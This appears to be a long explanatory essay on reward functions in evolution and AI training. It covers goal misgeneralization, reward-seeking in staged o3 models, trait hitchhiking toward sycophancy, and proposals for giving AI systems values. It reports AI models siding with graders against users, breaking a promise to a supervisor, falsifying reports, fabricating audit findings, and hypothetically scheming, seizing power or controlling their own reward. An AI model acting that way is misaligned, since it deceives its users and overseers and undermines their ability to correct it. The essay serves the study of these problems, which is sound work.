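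Zheng and colleagues compared inherited reward with two established methods that pass on behavior, or a readiness to learn it, from earlier lives. Agents trained by these methods performed well from the start, and one method did better overall than the inherited reward. The researchers then reversed the controls, so that the action for "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down. The inherited behavior now worked badly, but the inherited reward still worked because it depended on what happened to the agent, not on which action had caused it. This reward also helped agents with four additional diagonal moves and agents that learned by a different method.

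Animals seldom find left and right suddenly reversed, but a child's limbs do grow, and a reward for reaching food stays useful at every size. Natural selection can therefore favor specifying some goals and leaving the means to learning. Inherited behavior has advantages too. Nolfi and Floreano list several disadvantages of learning: a learner performs badly at first, may hurt itself, and may learn the wrong thing if it misses an important experience.

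In some conditions, evolution can make innate what animals previously had to learn. Nolfi and Floreano describe a 1987 model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan in which an organism has 20 possible connections and benefits only if all 20 are set correctly. There are about a million possible combinations (2²⁰), so the correct one is very hard to find by evolution alone. But some genes can leave a connection open, and the organism then tries settings at random during its life. An organism with 15 correct connections and 5 open ones has only 32 combinations to try. One with 16 correct and 4 open has only 16 combinations, so it usually succeeds sooner and leaves more offspring. Over the generations, more of the correct settings become innate, which biologists call the Baldwin effect.

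The model makes it easy for what is learned to become innate, since the same settings are right for everyone and genes and learning change the same connections. According to Nolfi and Floreano, less of what was learned became innate in Giles Mayley's 1997 simulations when small genetic changes did not correspond to small changes in behavior. The same would be true of an abstract value if, as some researchers argue, nobody can predict where in the brain a learned concept will form. The Baldwin effect is therefore a plausible way for a simple reflex or preference to become innate, but a doubtful one for devotion to a church.

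A learner's goal can be useful without resembling fitness. Nolfi and Floreano describe an experiment in which simulated animals reproduced according to how much food they found, but they learned during their lives only to predict what they would sense after each movement. In each generation, the best 20 of 100 animals had five offspring each, which inherited their parent's original connections and nothing it had learned. Animals that learned to predict found more food over their lives, and their populations improved faster and further than populations that could not learn.

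### Recent searches

Newer methods search for rewards with less computation or in more complicated worlds. In *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022) gave weights to events such as eating and drinking, then adjusted them so that the reward changed the agent's behavior in the same direction as the task's own score would. Their agents learned faster than those trained by competing methods on five sets of tasks, including one with a version of the hungry-thirsty world.

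*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) puts reinforcement-learning agents in a simulated world where their rewards evolve as they live. This is closer to nature than a search that stops when it finds the best reward, because which rewards work well can change as the population changes.

Researchers have also searched for better learning rules. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), several of Zheng's collaborators report a rule that a computer found by training many agents in many environments. It outperformed human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. In the terms of the innate-reward account, this search changed the learning dispositions but not the reward.

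*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) discusses whether a few general rewards, such as curiosity, could replace specific ones. One candidate is "empowerment", which rewards an agent for being where its actions can lead to many different outcomes. In the middle of a room, an agent with four possible moves can reach four different squares, which gives log₂4, or 2 bits. Against a wall, it can reach fewer. An agent with this reward may stay in a small area with plenty of options. Belikov proposes giving agents limited energy so that they cannot stay there forever. That would be another way the right reward depends on the surroundings.

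### Why people might inherit different rewards

The simulations suggest several reasons why people might end up with different reward functions even if evolution searches for the best one.

The best reward function depends on the learner's other settings. For each reward function, Singh and colleagues used the learning rate and the amount of random exploration that gave the highest fitness. A reward function that does very well with those settings may do poorly with others. Sexual reproduction keeps mixing the genes for rewards with the genes for learning, so a strong taste for novelty might help a cautious child but harm her reckless brother, in which case neither a strong nor a weak taste would be better for everyone.

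The best reward function also depends on the environment. In the hungry-thirsty world, a dislike of thirst is useful because a thirsty agent cannot eat. If some families lived where thirst interfered with eating and others where it did not, selection would favor different penalties for thirst in the two places. People who moved and married between the two places would have children with a range of innate rewards.

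Small departures from the best reward may lower fitness very little. Near the top of any smooth peak, the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance, so halving an error cuts the loss to about a quarter. Selection removes such small errors slowly, while mutations keep adding new ones. The narrow range of good thirst penalties suggests that rewards crucial to survival should vary less than others. Those rewards would then contribute little to heritability, just as the number of arms does, because the genes behind them would differ little between people.

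Finally, different rewards can sometimes do equally well. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) searched for rewards in Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth. A reward function could give 1 or 0 for having the ball in each of three regions of the screen: behind the opponent, between the players, and behind the agent. This made eight possible reward functions. The search selected a reward for having the ball behind the opponent when the goal was to win, and for having it anywhere except behind the agent when the goal was to keep the ball in play as long as possible. For the second goal, a person might have rewarded only having the ball between the players.

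When the goal was to lose, the search chose no reward at all. Several other rewards did about as well, including one for having the ball behind the agent, and the program broke ties at random. But many of these agents had learned nothing, and an untrained player loses anyway. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that different goals are equally good, unless the learners have learned to pursue them. Similarly, two people with quite different innate rewards may have the same number of children because the rewards are equally useful, or because their family size depends mostly on something else.

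None of these simulations has measured what twin studies measure. Most of them look for one best reward and ignore the differences that would remain in a population. Researchers could let a population's rewards evolve until its average fitness stopped rising, then calculate how much of the variation in learned preferences was due to the remaining variation in rewards. Agents would also need to be able to copy one another. The agents in the hungry-thirsty and box experiments live alone, so those experiments cannot show whether cultural learning would make innate rewards less important.

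### Evolution as a model for AI training

Some researchers see human evolution as a warning about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that natural selection favored only genetic fitness in our ancestors, yet people do not have fitness as their goal. They use contraception, for example. Training an AI toward an exact objective might likewise produce a mind that wants something else. Nate Soares, of the same institute, adds that human abilities work far outside the conditions in which they evolved, but the link between human behavior and fitness has held up much less well.

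This argument compares evolution to AI training and a person to the trained model. The simulations suggest instead that evolution corresponds to the outer search, which chooses a reward function and a learning rule, and that a person's lifetime corresponds to the training run. The best reward function in the hungry-thirsty world penalized thirst, which did not count toward fitness, so a learner trained on it could well come to dislike thirst for its own sake. People may likewise want what their innate rewards favored rather than fitness itself.

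Pope makes this objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). People sometimes describe the human taste for ice cream as a failure that appeared when a mind trained on the savanna entered the modern world. Pope replies that nobody alive today learned on the savanna. Ancient and modern people are more like two separate training runs with similar rewards and different data, so naturally they learn to like different things. The comparison between the taste for ice cream and an AI that behaves well in training but badly after release therefore fails.

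He also stresses that a brain adjusting its connections once a second would make almost a billion adjustments in 30 years, while evolution makes one per generation. Nearly everything a person has learned is lost at death, except what others have picked up. Pope thinks human abilities grew so suddenly because culture began to preserve more of this learning. AI developers already keep what a model learns in training, so he sees no reason to expect a similar jump from the same cause.

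Byrnes raises a related objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), where AGI means an AI with broadly human-level abilities. He expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves and then run it, much as a genome builds a brain that goes on to learn. An outer search that had to run a whole lifetime of learning to test each candidate would take far too much computation. The automated discovery of a learning rule for Atari games weakens this argument somewhat, since the rule outperformed human designs. But the agents in that search were small, and repeating the full training of a large language model thousands of times would still be extremely expensive. Byrnes thinks the useful comparison is with learning in a single brain, which can also end in unwanted goals, so he does not conclude that AI is safe.

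Pope's objection is convincing against the strongest use of the analogy. The human case cannot show that rewarding a learner for something fails to make it want that thing, because evolution never gave people a reward for fitness as such. It had no easy way to do so, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for a reward to strengthen. A language model, by contrast, has usually read a good deal about what its developers want before they begin to reward it.

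The analogy still holds for the choice of a reward function. The agents in the box experiment opened boxes for 10,000 steps when there was no food in them, because the search had selected a reward that would help them later. In a world where food never came, the same reward would have kept them opening boxes for life. Developers who change a reward until a model's test scores improve are also running an outer search, though with far fewer trials and a much better understanding of each one. Their tests can favor a reward that works only under test conditions, and a model that learns perfectly from that reward would still do the wrong thing elsewhere.

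## What reward training does to the motives of current AI models

AI developers choose the reward for their models, so they can test whether a known reward leads to a predictable motive. A model's motive here means the aim that best explains its choices in new situations, especially situations where two aims that earned the same reward in training would lead to different actions. A model can have a motive in this sense whether or not it has feelings.

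### Running right instead of finding the coin

The standard example comes from a 2022 study by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent earned its reward by collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent often ran past it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent still plays skillfully in the new situation but pursues a goal that matched the reward only in training.

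More training on the same levels would not have helped, because running right always led to the coin. A reward can correct a mistaken goal only if the training includes situations where that goal fails. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes a case where the training did include them. An agent searched a maze for cheese, which lay in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. Later it headed straight for the corner region, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. It went directly to the cheese only in a third phase. The reward rule stayed the same throughout, so someone who knew the rule but not how long training had lasted could not have said which goal the agent had.

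### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A language model's reward often comes from a grader, an automated process that scores its answers, for example by running tests on its code. A model that tries to get a high score from the grader and one that tries to do what the user wants will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues call the first kind a reward-seeker. They tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

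The experiment trains two copies of a model, each on about 9,000 invented documents such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, graders prefer double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then do ordinary programming tasks. If each copy tends to use the marks that its own documents say graders prefer, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the user's. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies cannot be imitating a model they have read about. The preferences must conflict because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

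The researchers express the result as a difference in log-odds:

gap = logit(rate if the grader favors the behavior) − logit(rate if the grader opposes it)

Here logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The log-odds scale keeps the measure useful for behaviors that are already very common or very rare.

They tested the method on three models they had trained, one each to please users, graders and OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in nearly every comparison. The exception was the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four tests, possibly because the original model already did. Changes in the gap are therefore easier to interpret than its size in any one model.

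The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant to increase ability and included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European laws. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the documents set users against leadership or the law, the degree to which the model favored one side changed comparatively little between versions, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to anything they read.

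*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on these experiments, also includes an honesty test. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with the gap calculated from the percentages.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
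|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed the late version's behavior. The documents did not teach it to break promises, since it did so about as often before reading any of them. A second test, in which the model could get ahead by falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern. This kind of honesty is worrying because it could disappear whenever the model concludes that nobody is grading it.

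Models that had learned to cheat on tests also sided more with the grader, which was predictable, but the size of the shift was not. Averaged over three comparisons, training that taught cheating raised the difference in one coding habit from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in another model, Kimi K2.5.

The effect may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a small project for a training course, and Olmo's training differed from o3's in many ways. But the o3 result comes from a single training run, and other experiments have shown how much runs with the same reward can differ.

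In one o3 transcript, the model reasons that it should ignore the user's request for an odd number because the grader rewards even ones. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn against relying on such anecdotes. They compare research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers were too quick to see human traits in their subjects. Højmark and colleagues label their transcripts cherry-picked and base their conclusions on the comparison between copies. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the two o3 versions had similar rates of writing about graders (30 to 32 percent of transcripts) and acting to please them (39 to 42 percent). Those rates show little of the increase that appeared when the researchers changed the models' beliefs.

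Even a large gap does not fully reveal a model's motive. The model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to keep training from changing some other goal. With either motive, it would respond to the documents in the same way.

### How a trait spreads when nobody rewards it

A reward can also change traits that it does not mention. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Let *s* be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it does not. Let *ω* be the factor by which one training update multiplies the probability of that answer, so that an answer which becomes 20 percent more likely has an *ω* of 1.2. Probabilities must still add up to 1 after the update, which means that *ω* averages 1. The change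 in the share of answers with the trait is then

average of (*ω* × *s*) − average of *s* = covariance of *ω* and *s*

Suppose a model gets half of its arithmetic questions right, and each question comes with a hint from the user. The hints are often correct, so 70 percent of the right answers agree with the hint, compared with 30 percent of the wrong ones. Overall, half of the answers agree. An update now multiplies the probability of every right answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8. The share that agrees with the hint becomes

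0.5 × 1.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.54

Agreement rose by 4 percentage points, although the reward depended only on correctness. Breeding animals for one trait can likewise change others. For example, mice that researchers bred for running also came to build their nests differently.

Some of the rise in this example is harmless, because a model that gets more answers right will agree more often with good hints. Soubki and colleagues therefore measured sycophancy with wrong hints only. They trained a small language model on arithmetic, with hints that were right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, and rewarded it only for correct answers. They then gave it 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints, and checked whether changing the hint moved its answers toward the hinted one. The changes in sycophancy they calculated from the equation closely matched those they measured.

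A close match is to be expected, because the equation follows from the definitions of its terms and must hold, apart from errors in estimating them. The equation also needs *ω*, which researchers know only after the update. It can therefore explain why a trait spread from one step to the next, but researchers can't use it to forecast the trait at the end of training from the reward alone. Its main practical use is to make developers measure traits they did not intend to change.

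The equation also helps explain why some behaviors vary so much between runs. If a trait is unrelated to reward, its covariance with *ω* averages zero, but in any finite batch of answers it will be slightly positive or negative by chance. These chance deviations can accumulate, much as genetic drift does in a small population. That may be why Feng and colleagues' puzzle-solving models differed so much in how often they admitted failure. Reward-seeking could drift in the same way if it doesn't affect a model's score.

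### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments they previously made only in words. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward.

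A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, and each update that rewards a strategy increases its weight by 1 percent. A narrow habit, such as always checking for a certain error, works in only one environment. A general strategy, asking what the grader wants, works in every environment but starts out 1,000 times rarer. If all 1,000 updates come from one environment, both grow about 21,000-fold, and the habit remains 1,000 times more common. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each environment's habit gets only 10 and grows by about 10 percent. The general strategy still gets all 1,000 and ends up about 19 times as common as any one habit. The calculation ignores that a rare strategy is seldom tried and so seldom rewarded, which would slow its growth.

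*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model. The less likely a model is to think about reward at the start, the more varied the training has to be before such thinking takes over. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between where it takes over and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. On this view, even a very rare inclination to think about reward could take over if training were varied enough.

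However, the inclination has to be present. In a simple model that Soubki and colleagues also tested, a trait could not spread if none of the possible answers had it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* adds that strategies a model tries early can crowd out others, because each success makes the same strategy more likely next time. In the kind of equation that *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) uses, a strategy becomes more common only if its advantage exceeds a shared threshold, so training can also discourage correct but less general ways of solving a problem. For instance, if most strategies succeed 80 percent of the time, one that succeeds 70 percent of the time may slowly disappear.

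The o3 results are consistent with the prediction about variety but do not test it. They compare earlier and later stages of one run, rather than copies of o3 given varied and narrow training with the same total number of updates. The prediction also doesn't specify which general strategy a model would learn, since doing what the user wants also works in every environment if the graders are accurate. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the reasons for expecting reward-seeking apply about equally to several similar motives. A model might care about its score, or about whatever makes training preserve its present tendencies. These motives would all produce much the same behavior until the model faced a situation where they favored different actions.

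### Small changes with wide effects

Instructions can change what a model learns from the same reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites experiments in which training on open cheating made models misbehave on unrelated prompts. One partial remedy is "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that the behavior is acceptable. The model still cheats and gets its reward, but it no longer violates its instructions, and less of the bad behavior spreads to other situations. Similarly, a child who bluffs at cards need not become a liar, because the rules allow bluffing. Predicting the motives of such models therefore requires knowing both which actions were rewarded and what instructions went with them.

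Rewarding good behavior in some situations can also improve it in others. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic scenarios improved a model's behavior on a range of other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated this with a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B. After only 100 training steps, it behaved better in subject areas outside its training and was harder to corrupt by asking it to play a hostile character. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that newer models had less room to improve and needed better training data.

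Developers can also get something quite different from what they meant to reward. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to uncover unwanted behavior in other models by questioning them. They tried one reward for how concerning its findings were and another for correctly identifying a behavior they had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model worked better. Rosu and Wang also had to include models with nothing planted, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. In hindsight each failure followed from the reward, but they found the failures by running the training.

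The outcome is even harder to predict when the reward has almost no fixed content. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small language model choose its own reward, and 60 runs produced characters as different as a party loyalist and a lover of the universe.

### Are language models evidence about brains?

Byrnes thinks language models are a poor guide to brain-like AI, a hypothetical AI that would learn within its lifetime from a built-in reward function. When a reader asked whether the helpfulness of current models shows that developers already know how to make AI helpful, Byrnes replied that their helpfulness was irrelevant because the two kinds of system differ too much.

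Byrnes stresses that language models and brains turn observation into behavior differently. A language model writes by outputting its own predictions of the next word, so if it can predict what a kind person would say, it can say the same thing without any reward for kindness. In a brain, prediction and action are more separate. A girl who has heard her mother say grace every evening can predict the words perfectly, but in Byrnes's view she will say them herself only if something motivates her. A brain-like AI could therefore understand human kindness very well and still have no inclination to be kind, so its good behavior would have to come from its reward function.

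If Byrnes is right, reward training mostly selects among tendencies that a language model has already learned from human text, whereas innate reward has to shape a child's values from the beginning. We would then learn little about how to make a brain-like AI truthful from evidence that brief reward training makes a language model more truthful.

The contrary view is that people are not pure reward learners either. Children spend years predicting what they see and hear, and they copy others long before anyone could have rewarded each thing they copy. On the cultural-learning account, childhood is much like pretraining, and later rewards adjust values learned from other people. Byrnes can answer that children copy the people they admire, and that admiration is an innate reward.

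Byrnes's objection does not apply to the CoinRun and maze agents, which learned from reward without reading any human text. These agents are tiny, but they show that a learner with a fixed reward can acquire a goal that only partly overlaps with that reward, as the innate-reward account says people do. The Price equation requires only that learning makes some behaviors more likely and others less likely, so it should also hold for a brain whose habits change, although nobody could measure *ω* for every thought a person might have.

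The o3 results are harder to apply to brain-like AI. The model could side with its grader only because it had learned the concept of a grader from text. A brain-like AI would start out like a baby, with no concept of its own reward circuits, but it might later read about its reward function and work out how to trigger it. Turner and Pope's juice drinker would refuse a wire that stimulated her sugar circuit, yet some people keep taking addictive drugs despite foreseeing the harm. Human experience therefore gives no firm assurance that a learner with other goals will leave its reward signal alone once it knows how to trigger it.

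## Proposals for giving artificial learners their values

Developers of an artificial learner must decide what to fix before it starts learning and what to leave to experience. Researchers have suggested copying human social drives, designing a different reward function, controlling when and where rewards arrive, and teaching values through text. These proposals all assume that developers can influence what an AI comes to value. Twin and adoption studies might seem to cast doubt on that assumption, since many find that a child's home has only a small effect on adult values.

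### Parents and programmers

Parents are a poor analogy for AI programmers because parents can't set their child's reward function or see the child's thoughts. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes compares a parent's praise with the reward supplied by the child's own brain. The table extends his comparison to programmers.

| | Parent and child | Programmer and AI |
|---|---|---|
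| Reward function | Parent cannot change it | Programmer writes it |
| Thoughts | Parent sees only behavior | Programmer can read some internal activity |
| Frequency of reward | Praise a few times a day, against perhaps 3,000 rewards from the child's own brain | As often as the programmer likes |
| Second attempt | None | Programmer can retrain from the start |

A tiny change to the reward can reverse what a program learns. *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a 2025 essay by Byrnes, describes a program that gets +1 for winning at Othello and −1 for losing. Swapping the two numbers makes the program expert at losing. In a reply to *The heritability of human values*, Byrnes imagines programmers who can read all of an AI's thoughts and press a reward button whenever they approve of its plans. He thinks they would eventually get an AI with the values they intended. Nobody can read an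 AI's thoughts that well, and the CoinRun agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, even though its designers controlled its reward.

A small shared-environment effect applies only to the range of homes studied. If the home explains 5 percent of the variation in some value, a child who moves from an average home to one that promotes the value more than 98 percent of homes do will shift by about 0.45 standard deviations (2 × √0.05). A developer can choose every text and task in an AI's training and is not limited to the range found in ordinary homes. Small effects of upbringing are therefore not evidence that training cannot instill values.

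The comparison with parents does hold in one respect, because children leave home and a brain-like AI would likewise go on learning after its developers released it. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (revised 2026), Byrnes suggests as a first approximation that developers should mostly forget about an AI's "childhood", because the AI will settle into whatever suits its reward function in the real world. But an AI's childhood could matter more than a person's because, as Byrnes adds, the AI might take irreversible actions, or rewrite its own code to protect its early goals, long before it had tried many ways of living.

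### Copying human social drives

Byrnes proposes that researchers work out which circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem produce human social and moral feelings, then write an edited version of those circuits into the reward function of a brain-like AI, which he calls a "social-instinct AGI". Its designers would not know its exact goals in advance, but they would trust it because they understood the drives and experiences that produced those goals.

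Byrnes describes the main drives in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). "Sympathy Reward" makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant when friends and people we admire think well of us. Both drives reverse toward enemies, so that people enjoy provoking them and seeing them suffer. Byrnes would leave the drives toward enemies out of an AI. He believes that compassion and the enjoyment of others' suffering come from separable circuits, so designers could strengthen compassion and remove the enjoyment of suffering, but he expects side effects and warns that other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

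Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AI that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Byrnes expects Approval Reward to counteract this. People who enjoy approval habitually imagine how they look to others, and come to take pride in keeping promises and respecting other people's wishes. The AI would also need to feel sympathy for the right things. Otherwise it might care as little about people as people do about bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

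Some people suggest raising an AI in a loving family without building in innate drives. Byrnes replies that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, often with terrible injuries as a result. Yudkowsky argued years earlier that a child's tendency to respond to kindness by becoming kind is a product of evolution, so designers would have to build it in. In a 2017 paper, Jilk and colleagues propose a family upbringing only after researchers have installed human-like social drives. Byrnes thinks this would probably work but might be too slow. An AI that ran 1,000 times faster than a brain could get through 20 years of experience in about a week, whereas 5,000 hours of live conversation would take 30 weeks without a break. He suggests letting the AI learn mostly from sped-up videos, with developers choosing which people it admires.

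Even an exact copy of ordinary human drives would not guarantee kindness, because some people with those drives are cruel. In a discussion of *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes attributes sociopathy mainly to weak approval and sympathy rewards. If he is right, designers could aim for the kinder end of the human range. Suppose differences in reward explain half the variation in kindness between people, and designers choose a reward two standard deviations kinder than average. The learner would on average be 2 × √0.5, or 1.4, standard deviations kinder than the average person. It would still have about a 2 percent chance of turning out less kind than average, for the same reasons that identical twins differ, and every copy of it would then be less kind than average too.

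This calculation assumes that the AI is like a person in every other way, and Byrnes thinks it almost certainly won't be. It would probably not grow up with a human body in a human community, and it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain has real ones. Researchers might also manage to copy only the fifth of the circuitry that produces most of human social behavior. The designers then could not rely on kind people alone as evidence that their AI would be kind. They would need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine, which nobody has. Byrnes calls his own account of the circuits armchair hypotheses that need experiments.

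The strongest objection is that human decency may depend on people having roughly equal power. Someone tempted to lie often imagines the shame of being caught, but a vastly more capable AI could be sure that nobody would find out. If it wanted admiration, it might alter people's brains to make them admire it more. Byrnes raises this objection in a dialogue with himself and replies that pride can work without any risk of discovery. People care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they can't gain that approval by manipulating anyone. A woman who goes to Mass may return a lost wallet because of what a saint would think of her.

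Byrnes concludes that motives such as pride can survive extreme differences in power, but only in certain kinds of mind. This argument is incomplete, because people who gain unchecked power often behave worse. Sustaining pride may require occasional contact with others who can disapprove, and no experiment has tested whether an artificial learner's pride would last without it.

### Designing a different reward

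Designers could also start from the goal they want the AI to have, such as designing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and look for a reward function that leads to it. Byrnes calls this approach "controlled AGI". He is less optimistic about it because there is no example of such a mind in nature, whereas human drives at least sometimes produce kind people. He recommends working on both approaches because their methods overlap.

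Almost any reward function can end up favoring lies if the developers catch too few of them. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point, a lie that works scores 2, and a lie that the developers catch loses 3. If they catch 90 percent of lies, the average lie scores 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.5, so honesty scores higher. If they catch only 10 percent, the average lie scores 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, so lying scores higher. Lying has the advantage whenever the developers catch fewer than one lie in five. A learner that gets better at lying can bring the catch rate below that level without any change in the reward function.

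In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that a reward based only on visible behavior will eventually lead a powerful learner to scheme. Human social drives are different because a thought can trigger them. Someone who realizes an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels pleased at that moment, and someone who secretly harms a distant stranger can feel bad about it. An AI could have a comparable reward if software detected and penalized the intention to deceive. However, the learner might then learn to plan deceptions that the detector misses, so developers would need evidence that the detector kept working as the learner changed.

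Another idea is to have the AI judge its plans by more than their outcome. Byrnes's example is an AI that rates each plan both on how many paperclips it will eventually produce and on whether people stay in control. The second rating has to cover the whole course of the plan, because an AI that cared only whether people ended up in control could seize power now and hand it back later.

Byrnes's current favorite, described in his 2026 notes, is an AI that wants to understand the risks of advanced AI and tell people what it finds, even when they would prefer not to hear it. He considers two ways it might come to take pride in honesty, and illustrates them with a wine connoisseur named Bob. Bob might take up wine because his friends admire people who know about it. Or he might love wine from the start, come to admire others who love it too, and then feel proud of being like them.

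Byrnes thinks the first route would be risky for an AI. If the AI wanted one particular person's approval, every reward would depend on how it came across to that person, and it could learn to seem honest instead of being honest. He would therefore combine Approval Reward with an innate dislike of confusion and a pleasure in understanding. He believes this combination explains his own scruples about honesty.

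One person's introspection is weak evidence, and Byrnes admits that the mechanism looks convoluted. He expects the plan to fail but considers the alternatives worse. Researchers could test part of the plan by training many simple learners with the dislike of confusion and many without it, then checking which ones report unwelcome facts to a listener who cannot verify them. A computer search could look for better rewards, as in the optimal reward problem, but only if its test could distinguish honesty from a convincing imitation.

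A reader of *Reward Function Design* suggested, as a further safeguard, that a learner could treat its reward as fallible evidence about what is good, much as people treat what they see as evidence about the world. The learner would then have a reason to avoid irreversible actions, since later evidence might show that it had been pursuing the wrong thing. This would help only if the learner kept some doubt about its reward as it became more capable.

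### Choosing when and where to reward

If shard theory is right, developers should pay more attention to the circumstances in which they give each reward. The baby in Turner and Pope's example came to want juice because her rewards followed thoughts about juice. A developer might likewise reward an AI for helping people while it is thinking about their needs, before it knows much about its training or how to deceive anyone. In the example with lies, the developers would do most of the honesty training while they could still catch nine lies in ten.

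According to Byrnes, proponents of shard theory sometimes add that a capable AI with good values could safely be given control of its own reward, since it would have a reason to use that control to preserve those values. Human adults can seldom do this because they have no direct access to the circuits that supply their rewards. But some people with an alcohol or opioid addiction come close, as Byrnes points out, by taking a drug that makes the addictive substance unpleasant or blocks its effects, so that their rewards match their considered goals. An AI that controlled its reward to protect a bad goal would be very hard to correct.

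Byrnes thinks the brain already restricts when some of this learning happens. In his account, a circuit learns to recognize other people and their feelings only while the senses detect someone nearby. The circuit still responds when people think about an absent friend, but it does not learn from those thoughts. Without this restriction, people might gradually learn that betraying friends who are far away has no unpleasant consequences. Developers could similarly let an AI's concern for people change only when they can reliably judge its behavior.

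The main objection is Byrnes's suspicion that an AI will learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because people's immediate reactions depend on how honest it seems. Early rewards might then strengthen the goal of seeming honest. Developers could give those rewards only on questions whose answers they can check, but this would not settle how the AI behaves on other questions.

Developers also have to decide when to stop adjusting the AI's goals. If they never stop, the AI will eventually find situations where the reward is mistaken. If they do stop, its goals may lose their original meaning as its understanding grows. For example, an AI that had learned never to say anything false might later discover how to mislead people with carefully chosen truths. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable and has no solution. He considers turning off learning after a fixed time too crude, but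 thinks limiting particular kinds of learning might help.

To test this approach, researchers would need to give learners the same rewards in different orders or settings, repeat each training run with many random seeds, and check whether the resulting values differ and whether they last. The results of inoculation prompting are encouraging evidence that context matters, but those from the puzzle-solving models suggest that chance can also matter a great deal.

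### Teaching values through text

Developers of language models already teach values largely through words. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* says that after pretraining, another model interprets written specifications, or a document such as Anthropic's "constitution" for its models, and turns them into a reward.

Training a model on written principles is the proposal closest to the cultural-learning account, because most of the content of the values comes from people. Written principles can include reasons and exceptions that would be hard to express in a formula, and outsiders can read and criticize them. However, the grader may misapply a sensible principle, so developers need evidence about the trained model's behavior as well as a good document.

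The strongest objection is that a model may learn to satisfy the grader instead of the principle, as later versions of o3 increasingly did. Defenders can reply that the o3 run included no safety training, and that developers can test for this problem by changing what a model believes its grader wants. They can also cite the small model that behaved better on unfamiliar subjects after training on good conduct. They still need evidence that such improvements last through long capability training and hold when the model believes nobody is checking.

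Byrnes also questions using text with a brain-like AI, because he does not know how to turn a complicated description, such as "what people would want if they knew more", into such an AI's motive. Understanding a principle would not make the AI care about it, so written principles would need to be combined with drives that made it want to follow them, or to please someone who followed them.

### Predicting a person's values from genes and relatives

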